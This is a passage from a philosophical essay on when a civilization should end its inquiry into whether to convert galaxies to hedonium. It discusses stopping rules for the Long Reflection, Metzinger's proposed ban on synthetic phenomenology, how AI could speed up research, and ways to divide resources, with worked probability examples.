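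The third argument is that rejecting hedonium wrongs nobody, because minds that never exist can't complain about not existing. It depends on the premise that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is a well-known challenge to this premise. A policy that uses up resources may lower the quality of life centuries from now, but it may also affect who meets whom, so that the people alive then would never have been born without it. The policy seems wrong even though none of them would have been better off without it.

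Even if the premise is true, it shows only that a civilization may reject hedonium, not that it must. Forbidding conversion requires the further claim that it might wrong somebody. If conversion produced hedonium that suffered, that hedonium would exist and so would have a complaint. Some philosophers accept an asymmetry in which the misery a new life would contain is a reason not to create it, but the happiness it would contain is no reason to create it. On that view, successful conversion is worth nothing and failure may be terrible, so no credence in success short of certainty could justify converting.

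The same asymmetry also counts against the alternative use if that means creating trillions of new people, because some would surely suffer, though most would be happy. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would therefore have reason to leave the empty galaxies alone for ever, apart from whatever existing people need. She wouldn't need to find out whether hedonium can feel pleasure, because no answer would give her a reason to build it.

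## What rule could people actually follow to end deliberation?

A civilization that hasn't rejected hedonium on principle still needs a way to end its inquiry. In the solvability model, it stops when solvability falls below a certain level. But nobody can observe solvability, and two honest people might estimate it very differently. A rule for many generations needs a trigger they can all recognize.

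Supporters of the Long Reflection have suggested several rules for ending it. People could stop when they confidently agree on an answer, or when their views still differ but have become stable and compatible enough to act on together. They could stop on a fixed date, or when new information and arguments no longer change anyone's mind. They could also settle on a compromise beforehand in case they never agree, such as dividing the resources or giving control to the winner of a vote.

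| People stop when | Someone answers the question | The question has no answer | The answer takes far longer than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| they confidently agree | They stop once enough people accept the answer | They may never stop | They wait for it |
| their views are compatible | They stop, perhaps before the answer arrives | They can stop | They may stop too soon |
| a fixed date arrives | They stop by that date | They stop on that date | They stop too soon if the date comes first |
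| nobody changes their mind any more | They stop some time after the answer | They stop once new ideas run out | They may stop during a lull |

Even a correct answer may not produce agreement. Suppose 20 groups must all accept the answer, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 accept it is only 36 per cent. A rule that requires agreement therefore has to allow some dissent.

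Compatible views are easier to reach, because people can agree on what to do without agreeing about consciousness. In the running example, someone with a credence of 0.05 and someone with a credence of 0.45 would both choose the alternative use. But they would agree on this before any research was done, and stopping then would be worth only 0.5. The best plan was worth 0.585, with solvability at 0.5, an average of 1,000 years to answer a solvable question and a loss rate of one in 100,000 a year. Agreement on what to do now is therefore a reason to stop only if further research is unlikely to change it.

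A fixed date keeps an insoluble question from delaying people for ever, but people have to guess the speed of research to choose it. Under the same assumptions, the longest worthwhile inquiry was 3,700 years, which is long enough to answer a solvable question more than 97 per cent of the time. If solvable questions took 10,000 years on average, people would answer them within that limit only 31 per cent of the time. The right limit for these slower questions, about 11,000 years, would raise this to two thirds.

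### When people stop changing their minds

If people reason well, their changes of mind must eventually become small or rare. Someone with a credence of 0.4 can't expect it to rise or fall on balance, and it must stay between 0 and 1, so the squares of all her future changes add up, on average, to at most 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. A change of 0.1 contributes 0.01, so she should expect no more than 24 changes of that size. If a community's credence kept swinging by 0.1 every decade for thousands of years, its members would be following fashion rather than evidence.

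It is hard to tell the end of learning from a pause. Suppose the answer depends on 20 discoveries, which arrive at random about once every 200 years. If people stop after 500 years without a discovery, they have only an 18 per cent chance of making all 20. If they wait for 1,000 years without one, the chance rises to 87 per cent. At a loss rate of one in 100,000 a year, the extra 500 years would lose about half a per cent of the value, so the longer wait is clearly better here. People should also ignore changes that couldn't affect the decision. For example, a credence that moved between 0.2 and 0.45 for ever would never give anyone a reason to convert.

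People may stop changing their minds because they have found the truth, or because they are exhausted or afraid to disagree. Suppose research would have a 50% chance of leading people to agree on the theory if it were true. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.4 in the theory should convert because of their agreement only if the chance of them agreeing on it if it were false is less than one in three. If social pressure made agreement equally likely whether the theory were true or false, agreement would be no evidence for it.

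To check for conformity, several groups could deliberate without contact and then compare their conclusions. If the groups disagree, the agreement within each one was weak evidence for its conclusion. If they agree, pressure within each group is a less likely explanation, though they might still share a human bias about minds. To check for exhaustion, people could bring in newcomers with different training and see whether they found anything to add.

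### A ban until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger proposed deferring a related decision until a set date. He wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. The ban on creating artificial experience, which he calls "synthetic phenomenology", would clearly cover hedonium.

He argues that nobody should risk a large and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could far outnumber human beings, and some of them might suffer. Nobody can calculate this risk without good theories of consciousness and suffering, and he thinks it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. He also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, which many people who want to build hedonium would deny.

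Metzinger's ban makes 2050 a date for review rather than for a final decision. He combines the ban with a duty to pay for research on artificial suffering, which might lead people to lift the ban early, extend it, or permit only certain kinds of artificial experience. He concludes that the ban should last until 2050, "or until we know what we are doing", but doesn't specify how much evidence would justify each outcome. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) lists this among the details still to settle, along with when the ban should start and exactly what it should cover.

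The missing criterion matters because the question will probably still be unanswered in 2050. Metzinger chose that date 29 years in advance. If people answered questions about consciousness as quickly as mathematicians resolved the conjectures in Bergal's sample, a solvable question would have about a 16 per cent chance of being answered in that time. If solvable questions took 1,000 years on average, the chance would be about 3 per cent.

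Without a criterion, people might keep renewing the ban. If they reviewed it every 30 years and had a 90 per cent chance of extending it each time, it would last 300 years on average, or 3,000 with a 99 per cent chance. To prevent this, the rule could require anyone who wanted an extension to name a piece of research that might change the decision and say when they expected the result.

Later critics have concentrated on the ban itself. Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument unsound because it attributes suffering, which we know only from living things, to machines that don't exist. He considers this a category error, like saying that the number two is blue, though he accepts the proposal as a general warning about uncontrolled AI development. But he reads Metzinger as claiming that every conscious system would suffer, whereas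 Metzinger says that we can easily conceive of self-conscious beings who don't. The case for the ban requires only that suffering is a real possibility. Discussing the properties of machines before they exist isn't a mistake either, since engineers do this when they assess a design for safety before building it.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) makes the more practical objection that avoiding the research won't ensure a good outcome, while doing it could provide better ways to tell whether a system is conscious. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) adds that the ban leaves open how researchers could do the experiments they need without harming the systems they study. Metzinger himself warned that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to cause it. Any rule that forbade conversion until researchers had a particular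 result would face the same problem if they could get that result only by building a little hedonium.

He argues that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that it wants to end, and experiences those states as undeniably real and its own. Experiments might therefore be safer if researchers used designs that lack at least one of these features. If he is right, a design without a conscious model of itself couldn't suffer. But it might also be unable to enjoy anything, in which case experiments on it would reveal little about whether hedonium could work.

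### How AI changes the clock

The longest timescales for the Long Reflection assume that humans do the thinking. Stocker quotes a passage from MacAskill in which 10 billion people work for 10,000 years, a total of 100 trillion person-years. AI systems that did the work of 10 trillion researchers could finish in a decade. *For A Deep Reflection* similarly claims that AI might fit a thousand years of progress into a few years, drawing on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought.

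Faster research can bring the stopping point much closer. Suppose AI made research 1,000 times as fast, so that a solvable question took an average of one year to answer. At a loss rate of one in 100,000 a year, the longest worthwhile inquiry would last less than 11 years instead of 3,700. If people still continued for 3,700 years and the question turned out to be insoluble, they would lose almost 4 per cent of the value.

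More thinking doesn't supply missing evidence, though. Suppose the answer requires 900 years of thought and 100 years of experiments that nobody can hurry, such as observing how hybrids of neurons and electronics develop over a lifetime. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would reduce the total from 1,000 years to about 101, only a tenfold speedup. If McClelland is right that no available evidence bears on machine consciousness, faster thought would only bring people to their learning ceiling sooner.

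A commenter on the essay objected that any step of reasoning may be mistaken, so people need to check their conclusions against the world. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, an argument with 100 steps would be sound only 37 per cent of the time. The commenter also doubted that AI could think in genuinely creative ways, and expected reflection to proceed at human speed. That is harder to believe after AI's recent advances in mathematics.

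It would therefore make sense to set the limit in research done instead of years, so that a decade of intense work could count for more than a century in which nobody worked on the question. The unit would have to be something like an independent approach pursued to an agreed depth, or a completed experiment. Hours of thought or pages of argument would be poor units, because an AI could write a billion essays that all made the same point.

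Galaxies would still move out of reach every year, so people would also need a final date in case research stalled or somebody kept adding to the list. They would stop deliberating as soon as they had a conclusive answer, completed the list or reached the final date. If they stopped without a conclusive answer, they would choose the commitment with the higher expected value given their evidence.

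### Has anyone finished reflecting?

A person might complete the list and still not feel ready to choose. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor considers when someone has reflected enough about what to value. He imagines ideal conditions, with unlimited time, a superintelligent adviser and simulated copies of oneself that live through different lives and report back. Someone who reflects open-mindedly there puts off forming convictions, by which Gloor means opinions that people guard and feel very confident they won't change. That person can't put them off forever, because reflection has to end in some view.

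If there is a moral truth, she should form convictions when she knows enough to recognize it. Gloor thinks there probably isn't one. In that case, her choice may always feel arbitrary, and she ends her deliberation partly by committing to certain principles. He thinks there is no single correct time to do this. The timing depends on how well she understands the options and whether she trusts further reflection more than her current views. Reflection has its own dangers. She might settle on a view just to be done with it, or spend centuries in the simulations comparing different kinds of pleasure.

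Gloor proposes testing whether someone would reach very different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order, or after some other small change in the process. If so, there is no single set of values for them to discover, and more reflection of the same kind won't help them choose between those conclusions.

This account fits questions of value better than the question of whether hedonium feels anything, because whether a computer is conscious doesn't depend on when people decide they have thought enough. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai asks how it can be safe to form moral convictions while so confused about consciousness. He would rather wait for technology that improves his thinking, unless the hope of getting it becomes very low. Gloor agrees that most people, perhaps all, are still confused about consciousness, and thinks it sensible to defer because the matter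 isn't urgent. The simulated copies wouldn't help much either, because their reports of new pleasures would be worthless unless they were conscious, and in that case the inquiry would already have created minds of the disputed kind.

Part of the question may still be about values. Gloor recalls describing it as "Which computations do I care about?" The word "conscious" may have no sharp boundary, just as "bald" has none. If so, for some designs there would be no further fact to discover, and people would have to decide how much borderline experience was worth. Forming a conviction about that would be a legitimate way to end deliberation.

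### Who says when it is over?

The people who apply the rule may have a stake in the result. Companies that build machinery for conversion would gain from an early decision to convert. Researchers might lose their jobs when inquiry ended, and people who had settled around unconverted stars might lose their homes.

Metzinger says such interests influenced the European Commission's expert group on AI, to which he belonged from 2018 to 2020. He reports that the group deliberately removed artificial suffering and two other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought deeper discussion would damage their marketing. He concludes that scientists must first find a solution themselves. This is one member's account, and scientists have interests of their own. It may be better to separate the people who do the research from those who judge whether it should continue,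 as in the gantenerumab trial, where an independent committee recommended stopping.

In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) considers how to win support for a long period of reflection from AI companies, governments and the public. The companies may sympathize with the aim but face commercial pressure, and governments face short-term political pressure. Most people don't try to maximize even the value of their own lives, so Arel expects that the wealth AI might create could keep them more than satisfied during the reflection. But people who are comfortable during it have little reason to insist that it end.

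Arel also discusses ongoing reflection, in which people think carefully before each major step and never reach a single final verdict. This works well for policies they can revise. They could also convert stars to hedonium one at a time, but each conversion would be irreversible, and they couldn't learn whether to convert the next star by watching the first one's hedonium run as designed.

Over a long inquiry, the people applying the rule may no longer share the values of those who wrote it. If limits on physical progress made people less rational and less capable of moral progress, as Larks (2022) fears in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, later generations would be worse judges of when to stop. If deliberation went well, they would be better judges, but a rule that nobody could amend would keep them from applying what they had learned.

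The rule could allow amendments but delay their effect to limit self-interest. If a change took effect only after a century, most people who voted for it would not live to benefit from it. At a loss rate of one in 100,000 a year, a century's delay would lose 0.1 per cent of the value. A civilization whose members lived for thousands of years would need a longer delay or some other safeguard.

### Dividing the resources

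If people still disagree when inquiry ends, they could divide the resources. In *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred (2024) looked for work on whether everyone should get a share of the universe to arrange as they liked or whether people should combine their preferences into one plan, but couldn't find any real discussion of this.

In the running example, an even split has an expected value of 0.45, less than the 0.5 from devoting everything to the alternative use. A split makes more sense if each use has diminishing returns. Suppose the value of each use grows with the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the resources gives half the full value. An even split is then worth about 0.64. A hedonist who adds up pleasure would reject this assumption for conversion, since on that view a second galaxy of hedonium is worth no less than the first. Even if only the alternative use had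 diminishing returns of this kind, the best plan would still be a split, with about 61 per cent of the resources going to conversion and an expected value of about 0.56.

Risk aversion can justify splitting the resources when conversion looks better but might fail. At a credence of 0.6, full conversion has the higher expected value, but someone cautious enough to value outcomes by the square root of their total value would convert only about 38 per cent of the resources. At a credence of 0.4, risk aversion doesn't justify a split, because the alternative use is both safer and better in expectation.

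Fear of regret is a reason to split the resources in half. If she commits everything to one use, she could end up 0.5 short of the best she could have done. With an even split, she falls 0.25 short whether the theory is true or false, and no other split has a smaller worst-case shortfall. This matters mainly to someone who can't assign a credence, since a person with a credence of 0.4 would expect to do better by choosing the alternative use.

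Groups with different credences may also divide the resources out of fairness or to avoid a conflict. Suppose one group has a credence of 0.7 and an equally large group has a credence of 0.1. If they fought for control with equal chances of winning, and the fight destroyed a fifth of the resources, the first group would expect a value of 0.48 and the second 0.24, each judging by its own credence. An even split would give them 0.6 and 0.3. They might do even better by dividing the resources according to what each group needs, since people need habitable worlds while computers can run almost anywhere with energy.

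Agreeing on the split in advance, however, may affect how people argue. The first group expects 0.6 from the split but only 0.5 if everyone settles on the alternative use, so it does better by refusing to agree when it is losing the argument. One remedy is to let an independent panel adjust the shares according to the evidence, though both groups would then try to influence the panel.

They would also have to fix the shares before anyone could gain by adding members. If shares depended on the number of people in each group, a group of digital people could enlarge its share by copying its members. Whether the copies should count might depend on whether they were conscious, which people would still not know.
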